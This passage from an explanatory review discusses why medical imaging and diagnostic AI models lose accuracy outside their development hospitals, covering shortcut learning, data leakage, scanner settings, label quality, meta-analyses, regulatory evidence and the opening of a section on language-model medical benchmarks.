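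Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for a particular shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, whose infected patients DeGrave and colleagues had combined with uninfected patients from another archive. An archive without these two shortcuts can therefore still become part of a dataset that has others.

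### The published COVID-19 models

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined how widespread such problems were. They read 319 papers from the first nine months of 2020 that described new models for X-rays or CT scans, and kept the 61 that documented their methods well enough for a detailed review (62 in the published version, according to the University of Cambridge). They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, although the X-ray papers reported accuracies between 88% and 99%.

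In 45 of the 61 papers, the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias. Some papers used X-rays of children as the uninfected group and X-rays of adults as the infected group, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Others used public collections that anyone could add images to, with no way to confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Forty-seven papers had only internal validation. One paper claimed external validation on a collection that contained the model's training data.

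Roberts and colleagues assessed the papers but did not rerun the models. Their review therefore shows that the evidence was too weak to justify clinical use, but not how each model would have performed at a new hospital.

### Symptoms in COVID-19 recordings

Who takes part in a study can create a similar problem even when the equipment is the same. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. With a random split, their best model had an AUC of 0.846.

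The model's AUC fell to 0.619 when it was tested on infected and uninfected people matched by age, gender and reported symptoms. Matching removed about two-thirds of its lead over chance. Many participants came from the national testing programme, where most people had sought a test because they felt ill. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was therefore 0.66 in the study, compared with 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A model that responds to audible symptoms does much better in the study than in that population.

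Matching also removes some real information, because a cough is a symptom of COVID-19. The fall to 0.619 therefore doesn't prove that the recordings were useless, and Coppock and colleagues tested whether they added anything to a questionnaire. They built a test group to resemble the general population, in which 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A questionnaire model that used only symptoms and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, the audio model had 0.733, and a combination had 0.787. On another team's dataset, the questionnaire model beat the audio model by more, with 0.81 against 0.68.

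The remaining 0.619 may not come from the infection either. The researchers suspected background noise or unreported symptoms, and accuracy dropped almost to chance when they removed cases that such cues could explain. The check was exploratory, and part of the drop is built into it, because the removed cases were ones that a simple classifier had got right.

### Leakage between training and test sets

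Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training. A common form in brain imaging comes from splitting MRI scans by slice. Each scan consists of many two-dimensional slices, and neighbouring slices from one patient look almost alike. If researchers pool all the slices and split them at random, most patients have slices in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn to recognise a patient's brain and repeat the diagnosis it was labelled with in training.

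To measure the effect, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained the same three networks on the same scans with both kinds of split (*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*). The table gives the range of test accuracy across the three networks. Each dataset was half patients and half healthy people, so guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | People | Split by patient | Split by slice |
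|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Parkinson's disease (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease (Versilia) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row is the clearest evidence. Yagis and colleagues gave each person in the OASIS data a random diagnosis, so nothing in the images could predict it, yet the networks reached about 95% with the slice split. The researchers also identified nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with clear leakage, which had reported accuracies between 90% and 99.9%. The size of the inflation depends on the networks. In many of the patient splits, theirs fitted the training scans almost perfectly but did much worse on new patients, so better-trained networks would probably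 have shown less inflation.

Leakage is harder to avoid when a public dataset has no patient identifiers. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) audited a popular collection of 7,200 brain tumour images on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The curator had described the latest version as free of duplicates, but 1,269 of its 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. The researchers traced most of the tumour images to an older collection that did identify patients. Of the 917 test images from that collection, 915 came from patients who also had images in the training set.

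Duong and colleagues then trained identical models on two splits of the same images. One split kept together the duplicates that an earlier, less thorough search had found, and the other kept together all images known to come from the same patient. For most models, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower with the patient split. It barely changed for images with no copy or related image in the training data, which supports leakage as the cause. A completely uncontrolled split could inflate accuracy more, since the first split had already removed some of the leakage. The researchers had previously estimated the effect at under half a point by comparing leaked test images with clean ones, but the clean images also came from different sources.

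Papers still report high scores on such data. *BrainFusionNet* reports a cross-validated accuracy of 98.92% on a four-class Kaggle collection assembled from several public sources. Its developers kept altered copies of test images out of the training data, but without patient identifiers they could not prevent images from the same patient from appearing in both training and test data.

Leakage also occurs outside imaging. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with leakage and 86% for those without. In their own experiments on three datasets, splitting recordings into short segments and dividing the segments at random between training and test sets raised accuracy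 by up to 33 percentage points. The same procedure raised the accuracy of a recent foundation model for such recordings by 13 to 29 points.

Leakage between training and test data inflates a model's score at its home hospital. If the model then does worse at another hospital, part of the drop comes from that inflated score, and differences in scanners or patients don't explain that part.

### Scanner settings

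To isolate the effect of a scanner, researchers need images of the same patients that differ only in how they were produced. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) simulated such images from 21 chest CT scans containing 126 lung nodules, adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose or averaging neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones. Soliman ran a publicly available detection model on both the original and altered scans.

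| Condition | Nodules found (of 126) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 57 | 45% |
| Lower dose (two levels) | 52 and 53 | 41% and 42% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26% |

With so few scans, only the last row gives much evidence of an effect. Under the other conditions, the model found four or five fewer nodules. Even if it had lost five and gained none, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06, so the data can't distinguish a small effect from none. The loss of 24 nodules at 5 mm is too large to be chance if the nodules are independent. But the nodules come from only 21 people, one of whom had 10 that the model missed under every condition. A test of one model on 21 scans can show that thick slices could cause a serious loss, but not how large the loss would be at a typical hospital or for another product.

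The 45% on the original scans is harder to interpret. Soliman presents it as a model's performance on external data, but the model was trained on LUNA16, whose scans come from the same archive as his test scans. Some of the 21 test scans may even have been used in training. A score this low on scans from the training archive suggests a problem with the set-up, such as the image preparation or the threshold, more than a difference between hospitals.

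Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, used real settings and more people. They took the scans of 300 participants in a Chinese lung screening study, all from one scanner, produced several versions of each from the same raw data, and ran a commercial detection product on them. Two radiologists had agreed that 111 of the participants had a "risk-dominant" nodule, the one that determines a person's follow-up.

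With a medium-soft kernel (a CT sharpness setting), the software identified 86 of the 111 people, a sensitivity of 77.5%. With a sharp kernel, it identified 35, or 31.5%. Specificity was similar, at 87.3% and 91.0%. The software found 87% of the nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 82% with the sharp one, but with the sharp kernel it misjudged their type. It agreed with the radiologists on the type of 50 of 57 nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. For example, it classed one solid nodule as calcified, and calcified nodules don't count as risk-dominant.

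The patients, scanner and software were identical, so the kernel must have caused the fall. A hospital that uses sharp kernels by default could therefore get a much worse result from the same product, even with the same kind of patients. The size of the fall could be specific to this product, though, and the radiologists had searched for nodules on medium-soft kernel images, which may have favoured that kernel. Changing the slice thickness from 1 mm to 2 mm made no significant difference (77.5% against 74.8%), which fits Soliman's small change at 3 mm.

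### Labels and definitions of disease

Label errors alone can lower a model's measured accuracy considerably. Suppose software that reads radiologists' reports labels 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 really show pneumonia. It finds 900 of these but also labels 450 of the other 9,000 as pneumonia. The model being tested has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are unrelated to the software's. Of the 1,350 X-rays labelled "pneumonia", the model flags 810 that show pneumonia and 45 that don't. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 855 of 1,350, or 63%.

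The error can also go the other way. If the software regularly misses the cautious wording that radiologists use for faint pneumonias, a model trained on its labels learns not to flag them. A hold-out test with the same kind of labels counts the missed pneumonias as correct answers. The model's score will fall at a hospital where radiologists label the images directly, even though those labels are better.

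DeGrave and colleagues tested whether their networks did worse on a Spanish dataset because it defined a positive case differently. Most of the infected patients in their first dataset came from journal figures, which tend to show visible disease. Those in the Spanish dataset had positive laboratory tests, and some probably had normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabelled the same Spanish X-rays, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The networks trained on the first dataset still did much worse on them, so the difference in definition didn't explain the drop.

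The COVID-19 papers defined a case in widely varying ways. Roberts and colleagues found that 23 of the 32 papers using private data relied on a laboratory test. Some of the others took the diagnosis from the images, so their models learned to agree with image readers, and their scores are weak evidence of how well they detect infection. Expert labels also vary. In Mao and colleagues' study, one radiologist found risk-dominant nodules in 114 people and the other in 101, and they chose the same nodule in only 85.

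The evidence on report-derived labels is less direct. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists disagreed with many of these labels, and Chapagai and colleagues' network did better in Hanoi, where radiologists had supplied the labels. None of these teams isolated the effect by training the same network twice on the same images, once with each kind of label, and comparing the two versions at another hospital.

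### Remedies applied during training

The most common proposal is to train on data from several hospitals, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on single X-ray archives and on pairs of them. Networks trained on the Boston archive or the Stanford archive alone each reached an AUC of 0.76 on NIH images, and one trained on both reached 0.77. Adding NIH images to the Boston ones lowered the AUC on Stanford images from 0.73 to 0.69. The combined set had fewer than half as many X-rays as the Boston archive, which may explain part of the loss. Another likely reason is that the network could tell the two archives apart and use the source as a shortcut, as in Zech and colleagues' experiment.

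Adding sites therefore helps little if diagnosis and site remain linked. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients. Selecting participants carefully also has limits. When Coppock and colleagues trained their audio model on matched participants, its AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.635 on one matched test set and fell from 0.621 to 0.604 on another. Matching stopped the model from relying on symptoms, but there was little else for it to learn.

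Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, so that the model depends less on details such as orientation or brightness. Duong and colleagues used random crops, flips, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast on their tumour images. Their fine-tuned models were still right on only 46% to 62% of the 76 gliomas (a type of brain tumour) from a minor source, compared with about 94% of tumour images from the main source. Duong and colleagues didn't train the same models without augmentation, so it may have helped somewhat.

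They also tried to remove the differences between sources by cutting away the background, cropping every image to the head and putting brightness on a common scale. A simple classifier given only an 8 × 8-pixel thumbnail of the cleaned image still chose the correct class out of four 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. Coarse anatomy and slice angle had survived the cleaning, and both were related to the source. When the researchers covered the tumours with a plain patch, the accuracy of three types of classifier fell by only about two to three percentage points.

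Domain generalisation methods train a model to ignore the source of an image. In one version, a second network predicts the source from the first network's internal features, and training penalises the first network whenever the prediction is correct. DeGrave and colleagues point out that such methods can't work when all infected patients come from one source, because removing the information about the source also removes the information about the diagnosis.

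The approach is more promising when researchers have images of the same tissue from different scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that large models for microscope slides, which developers expected to cope better with new equipment, still gave different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. The paper adds a training term to counteract this and tests it on predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer. The models transferred better between scanners and predicted the mutation at least as well as before. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also recommends matched images as a practical way to improve such models after their initial training. Both methods address differences in how laboratories produce images and would not correct differences in labels or patients.

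### Estimating transfer without outside data

Ong Ly and colleagues also propose a way to estimate external performance when no external data are available. They train a second model on images whose pixels they have scattered at random. The scattered images contain no anatomy, only the overall mix of light and dark, so any success must come from that mix. They treat it as a shortcut and subtract it:

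estimated external AUC = hold-out AUC − AUC on scattered images + 0.5

The 0.5 adds back the AUC that chance alone would give. For the Boston archive, the hold-out AUC was 0.85 and the scattered AUC was 0.63, so the formula gives about 0.72. The researchers applied the same idea to other data by scattering the time points of a heart tracing or the letters and words of a clinical note. The table shows some of their results. Small differences from the formula come from rounding.

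| Training data | Hold-out AUC | AUC on scattered data | Estimated external AUC | Measured external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford X-rays, tested at the NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
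| Clinical notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the estimate was 0.04 too low, while the hold-out AUC was 0.20 too high. The estimate was much more accurate where the hold-out score was very misleading, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. For the Stanford archive, however, the hold-out AUC was closer to the external result than the estimate was.

The method assumes that the mix of light and dark, or of high and low values, is never a sign of disease, but the heart tracings suggest that it can be. One of the two conditions tested was thickened heart muscle, which doctors diagnose partly from unusually high voltages. Scattering the time points does not change those voltages, so the subtraction removes a real signal along with the shortcuts. Consistent with this, the model trained on scattered tracings still had an AUC of 0.60 on scattered tracings from the external dataset, the highest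 such figure in the study.

The method can also miss shortcuts that depend on shape. A side marker covers so few pixels that it almost disappears when the image is scattered, so the method would probably give little warning of the cue that DeGrave and colleagues found. It gives the same estimate for every new hospital, 0.73 for a model trained on the Boston archive, whether the model moves to Stanford or to a hospital with older machines and younger patients. It can give early warning that a hold-out score is too high, but a hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients.

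## Reviews that pool external validation studies

The Thai chest X-ray system's AUC fell by 0.024 outside its home hospital, and the tuberculosis network's fell by 0.370. Researchers collect published external validations in systematic reviews to find out how large a drop is typical. Some reviewers compare each model's internal score with its external score. Others compare the average of all internal results for a disease with the average of all external results, although the two averages usually come from different models and patients.

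### The typical loss in radiology

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared the internal and external performance of deep learning models that diagnose disease from images alone. They searched for papers published between January 2015 and April 2021 and kept 83, which described 86 algorithms. Gao concludes that only 1.4% of the 6,018 papers that Yu and colleagues reviewed used external data. The true share is probably higher, because the reviewers reached 83 only after also excluding models that used other methods or other kinds of data.

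Of the 86 algorithms Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed, 70 (81%) did worse on external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05, which they called modest, for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10, which they called substantial, for 21 (24%). AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full distribution of changes in AUC.

| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms |
|---|---|
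| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 either way | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Forty-two of the 86 lost 0.05 or more, so the median change was a loss of slightly under 0.05. The external datasets were smaller than the development datasets, which makes the external scores noisier, but noise alone would raise about as many scores as it lowered. Here 42 scores fell by 0.05 or more and only 4 rose by that much, so most of the loss is systematic. Leakage and other inflation of the internal scores may account for part of it.

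A loss of 0.05 in AUC can greatly increase the number of missed cases. Suppose a model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier pneumonia example, and a hospital sets the threshold to give 90% specificity. Sensitivity is 85% with an AUC of 0.95 and 70% with an AUC of 0.90, so a "modest" loss doubles the number of missed cases. With an AUC of 0.85, a "substantial" loss, sensitivity is 57%.

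Yu, Mohajer and Eng found no study characteristic that predicted the size of the loss. In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they say that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a statistically significant effect. This agrees with Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, in which the largest archive produced the worst transfer. However, it is weak evidence that size makes no difference, because the 86 algorithms covered different diseases, body parts and types of scan, and those differences could easily hide an effect of size within any one task.

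The 2022 review has other limits. Almost half of the algorithms analysed chest images, and only three studies collected any data prospectively. The studies also varied too much for Yu, Mohajer and Eng to pool the results into a single estimate with a margin of error.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed papers from January 2022 to June 2025. They report a smaller median loss of about 0.03 in AUC, and falls in specificity of up to 24 percentage points. The evidence for both figures is limited, since only six studies of CT or MRI met their criteria. Four of the six gave an AUC for both internal and external tests, and the losses were 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04.

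Four studies also gave specificity for both internal and external validation. It rose in two, fell by one point in another, and fell from 94% to 70% in the last, in which researchers tested a neck fracture detector on older trauma patients. Suleman and colleagues write that specificity often fell more than sensitivity, but in their table sensitivity fell in three of the four studies and specificity in only two. They searched for papers that mentioned both internal and external validation and found 342 records, so they probably missed many relevant studies. Whittle and colleagues found 89 external validations in two months of cancer research alone.

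The median also depends on which version of a model the reviewers count. One team in the review trained a network to detect multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI. Its external AUC was 0.836 with ordinary training and 0.933 after the researchers added synthetic lesions made by a generative network. The reviewers counted the second version, which lost 0.02 from an internal AUC of 0.95. The first version lost 0.11 from the same internal score, and counting it instead would raise the median loss from about 0.03 to 0.04.

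A loss of 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical published imaging model, though in the larger review about one model in four lost 0.10 or more. Performance usually falls in other fields too. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) covers 264 studies of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, gait, brain scans and other data. Only 20 studies (7.6%) had an external test, and performance fell in eight of the ten that allowed a within-study comparison. The median accuracy of 95.3% across the field thus comes almost entirely from internal tests. The review mainly covers the most cited papers, so these figures may not hold for less prominent ones.

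### Meta-analyses of single diseases

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.89 in external ones. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a 2022 meta-analysis, reports a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) pools models that detect age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, from retinal photographs. It reports no significant difference between studies with and without external validation. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers models for lupus, an autoimmune disease. The table gives the pooled sensitivity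 and specificity from all four.

| Disease | Studies with internal results | Sensitivity, specificity | Studies with external results | Sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gastric cancer | 15 | 91%, 93% | 4 | 82%, 83% |
| Breast and cervical cancer | 15 | 89%, 83% | 8 | 83%, 85% |
| Macular degeneration | 5 | 90%, 91% | 9 | 91%, 94% |
| Lupus | 20 | 92%, 94% | 9 | 90%, 92% |

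The two halves of each row describe different sets of studies, so the difference between them is not necessarily the performance a model loses in a new setting. Liu and colleagues published enough detail to check how much this matters for gastric cancer. The next table uses their counts for the four studies that ran both kinds of test.

| Study | Sensitivity, internal to external | Specificity, internal to external |
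|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2019 | 59% to 42% | 86% to 80% |
| China, 2020 | 96% to 90% | 82% to 87% |
| Korea, 2023 | 74% to 81% | 97% to 90% |
| China, 2023 | 90% to 93% | 77% to 68% |
| Average | 80% to 76% | 85% to 81% |

These four models lost about four points on each measure, while the pooled figures suggest losses of nine and ten. So roughly half of the apparent gap, or somewhat more, exists because the teams that ran external tests had lower internal scores. Some of the other eleven studies had internal scores that look too good. One, a cross-validation at a single Japanese hospital, missed one of 532 cancer images and raised no false alarms on 1,845 others. The averages also don't show that the four models' external sensitivity ranged from 42% to 93%.

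The result for macular degeneration is weak evidence that these models transfer without loss. Luo and Wang had only five studies without external validation, and the 95% confidence interval for their pooled specificity runs from 76% to 97%, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. The results are also not independent, because eight of the 14 studies used images from one well-photographed group of volunteers in the Age-Related Eye Disease Study, a long-running research project in the United States.

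### What a pooled sensitivity means for the next hospital

In the nine lupus studies with external validation, the pooled sensitivity was 90%. The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 77% to 96%, while the 95% prediction interval, which gives the range expected in a new setting, runs from 32% to 99%. A hospital that knows only that a lupus model resembles those in the nine studies should be prepared for it to miss anywhere from one to 68 of every 100 patients with lupus.

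The values inside the interval are not equally likely. The two published intervals imply a between-study standard deviation of about 1.2 on the log-odds scale, which would put the true sensitivity below 73% in about one study in six. The interval extends much further down because nine studies give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation.

The interval also reflects differences between models, tasks and hospitals. Each of the nine studies tested its own model. Five models were for identifying lupus, three for detecting its effects on the brain, and one for detecting kidney damage. The inputs ranged from tissue slides to photographs of the retina. A hospital buying one model might face a narrower range, but estimating that range would require results for the model from several sites, and each study contributed only one result to the pool.

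I², a common summary of a meta-analysis, can make such evidence look more consistent than it is. It estimates the share of the variation between study results that comes from real differences instead of sampling error. It was 38% for external sensitivity, which by convention counts as low. But when the studies are small, sampling error is large, so real differences of 20 or 30 percentage points can still make up a small share of the total variation. Wang and colleagues make this point and rely on the prediction interval instead.

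The other summary is a certainty rating under GRADE, a system for judging the strength of medical evidence. Wang and colleagues marked evidence down for inconsistency only if I² exceeded 50%, so they rated the external validation evidence "high". That rating applies better to the 90% average than it applies to a forecast for any particular hospital.

### Why the averages may mislead

External scores can be too high because the external cases are easy. In Yu, Mohajer and Eng's review, the study with the largest rise in performance on external data used a public set of breast ultrasound images with "very straightforward examples". Their other possible explanation for the rise is that the images contain cues unrelated to the disease, such as text.

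Enriched test sets, which contain far more disease than a clinic would see, can also make a positive result seem more reliable than it would be in practice. Early gastric cancer made up 36% of the cases in the internal tests that Liu and colleagues pooled. They applied this prevalence to the external sensitivity and specificity and calculated that a flagged image has a 73% chance of showing cancer. If 1% of the images showed cancer, as might happen in screening, the chance would be below 5%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' accuracy supports a potential role in clinical decisions.

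Excluding poor images also improves a model's score. Most of the macular degeneration studies excluded photographs that graders could not read, but a screening clinic still has to manage those patients. If 10% of healthy people have unreadable photographs and the clinic refers them all to a specialist, a specificity of 93% on readable photographs falls to about 84% overall.

Developers who test their own models can influence the result in many ways, such as by choosing the external hospital. Luo and Wang found a pooled specificity of 96% in studies with vendor involvement and 88% in the rest. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Commercial products may also be better than academic prototypes, and we can't distinguish that explanation from bias by comparing different studies.

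Unpublished failures are the hardest problem to measure. A team whose model does badly at a second hospital may drop the external test from its paper or never submit the paper. Reviewers often use Deeks' test, which checks whether small studies report better results than large ones, a pattern expected if small studies with poor results go unpublished. Luo and Wang found no such pattern and report no significant publication bias. Wang and colleagues also had a negative test but are more careful, noting that it detects only effects of study size, has little power with few studies, and can't rule out selective reporting by researchers.

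If half of all results with a loss of 0.10 or more never reached a journal, the 21 such algorithms in Yu, Mohajer and Eng's review would represent 42, and the share with a loss that large would be 42 of 107, or 39%, instead of 24%. Nobody knows what proportion of such results actually goes unpublished. Some bias also runs the other way, because researchers who set out to demonstrate poor transfer, as several academic teams in the earlier experiments did, have a reason to publish large losses.

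### How rarely outsiders retest a published model

Tests by people with no stake in a model would reduce several of these biases, but they are scarce. Hameed, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-research*, found 98 studies describing 145 models for diagnosis or prognosis in three leading radiology journals from 2013 to 2015. They searched the literature up to August 2022 for later external evaluations of these models and found six, five of them by researchers at other institutions who had not helped develop the model. Over the same period, other papers cited the 98 studies 4,224 times, about 700 citations for every external evaluation.

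Part of the reason is that only 20 of the 98 studies printed the equation another team would need to run the model. The models were regressions from before the spread of deep learning, so the 6% may not apply to current systems. An outside team testing a neural network needs the trained network itself, since no equation in a paper could replace it.

AI for mammography has had more independent testing. *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues, 2022) covers 13 studies up to December 2020, with 148,361 patients. Ten of the studies evaluated commercial products. AI alone was more accurate than radiologists in three of five comparisons, with AUC gains of 0.02 to 0.13. Radiologists combined with AI did better than radiologists alone in all five comparisons of the two.

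These results are encouraging, but the independent studies still had other problems. All 13 used past mammograms. In nine studies, there were concerns about how the researchers had selected patients, and in nine there were concerns about the reference standard. Only two studies obtained cancer diagnoses from a regional cancer registry. Without a registry, a study may count a woman as healthy if another hospital finds her cancer a year later. If the model flagged her mammogram, the study would then count a correct detection as a false alarm.

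### Evidence for products on sale

Most of the models in these reviews never became products, but the published evidence for those that did has grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 radiology AI products with a CE mark, the certification required for sale in the European Union. By March 2023, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020.

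The rise is partly due to existing products gaining papers as they aged. Among the 85 products on both lists, the share with at least one paper went from 39% to 81%, which implies that only about half of the newer products had one. Having "at least one" paper can also mean having very few, since 39% of all products had between one and three.

Antonissen and colleagues sorted the papers by the levels of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. Of the 421 papers added since 2020, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and 24% measured effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, about the same proportion as in earlier papers. Of the products, 34% had no published evidence, 35% had evidence only on technical performance or accuracy, and 31% had evidence at a higher level. The lowest of these higher levels includes experiments in which radiologists read images with and without the software, so a product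 can be among the 31% without evidence that it benefits patients.

| Share of papers | Up to 2020 | Added by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Data from several countries | 15% | 11% |
| Independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Prospective | 19% | 16% |

Only the increase in data from several centres is statistically significant. The other changes could be due to chance, but they show no sign of improvement. Vendors were involved in more than half of the newer papers. Manufacturers must monitor their products after sale but don't have to publish the findings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. A more recent review of lung nodule software, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* in May 2026, again found little high-level clinical evidence.

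The papers also seldom show how well a product works for different groups of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in each group. In most cases, developers had collected the necessary information but did not report the result.

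In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, three-quarters of them in radiology. The number of test sites was missing from 81.6% of the summaries, the sample size from 53.3% and demographic information from 95.5%. Among the summaries that gave figures, the median was four sites and 300 patients.

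Four sites are too few to predict performance at a fifth. In the earlier example, with an average AUC of 0.85 and a between-site standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction interval from four sites would run from 0.61 to beyond 1. A hospital could calculate this interval only if the manufacturer published a separate result for each site.

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 1,227 summaries, up to July 2025, by using a language model to extract the details. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at several sites rose from about 20% to more than 50%, while the share with prospective testing stayed at around 10%. When checked against 130 summaries that researchers had read by hand, the language model recognised 90% of the multi-site studies but also wrongly labelled 15% of the others as multi-site.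 Correcting for errors of that size would lower the early figure to about 7% and the recent one to about 47%, so the rise is real if the error rates stayed constant.

The two studies are compatible because Lin and colleagues counted summaries that stated the number of sites, over almost three decades, while Li and colleagues counted any mention of several sites and followed the change over time. A summary can say that the images came from "multiple" hospitals without giving a number. Reporting on patients also seems to be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of their summaries, 43.5% reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity.

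Most of these devices reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route accounts for 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. A manufacturer may therefore have tested a device at more sites than its summary mentions, or at none of its own. Lin and colleagues found published papers for 39.4% of the devices. For the rest, the summary may be the only public account of where the test patients came from.

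## Benchmark tests of general-purpose AI models in medicine

Each model discussed so far does one task, such as scoring X-rays for pneumonia. General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, including medicine. They are large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, and many also accept images. Researchers usually measure their medical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The popular MedQA benchmark uses questions from medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%.

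A model's score on a hold-out test set of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A supports a claim about hospital A, because the X-rays represent its patients. Benchmark exam questions don't represent any group of patients, because their writers chose the cases and decided which symptoms to mention. A confidence interval for a benchmark score therefore gives a plausible range for the model's score on similar questions, but not for its performance in any clinic.

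Companies and journalists still use such scores to make claims about doctors. In October 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that a Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the tool diagnosed 83% of the cases in a simulation. The first headline leaves out the simulation, and its present tense makes the claim generalised in Peters and colleagues' sense.

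### Removing images and changing answer options

Researchers at Microsoft had already tested how much such scores mean. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint of a study that appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The researchers then asked the same questions without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows five models' accuracy with and without images. It omits the sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, which scored far lower throughout.

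| Model | JAMA (1,141 questions) | NEJM (743 questions) | NEJM, image essential (175 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% → 83% | 81% → 68% | 66% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% → 75% | 80% → 65% | 67% → 37% |
| o3 | 85% → 83% | 81% → 67% | 62% → 38% |
| o4-mini | 80% → 78% | 76% → 66% | 59% → 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 69% | 67% → 37% | 46% → 3% |

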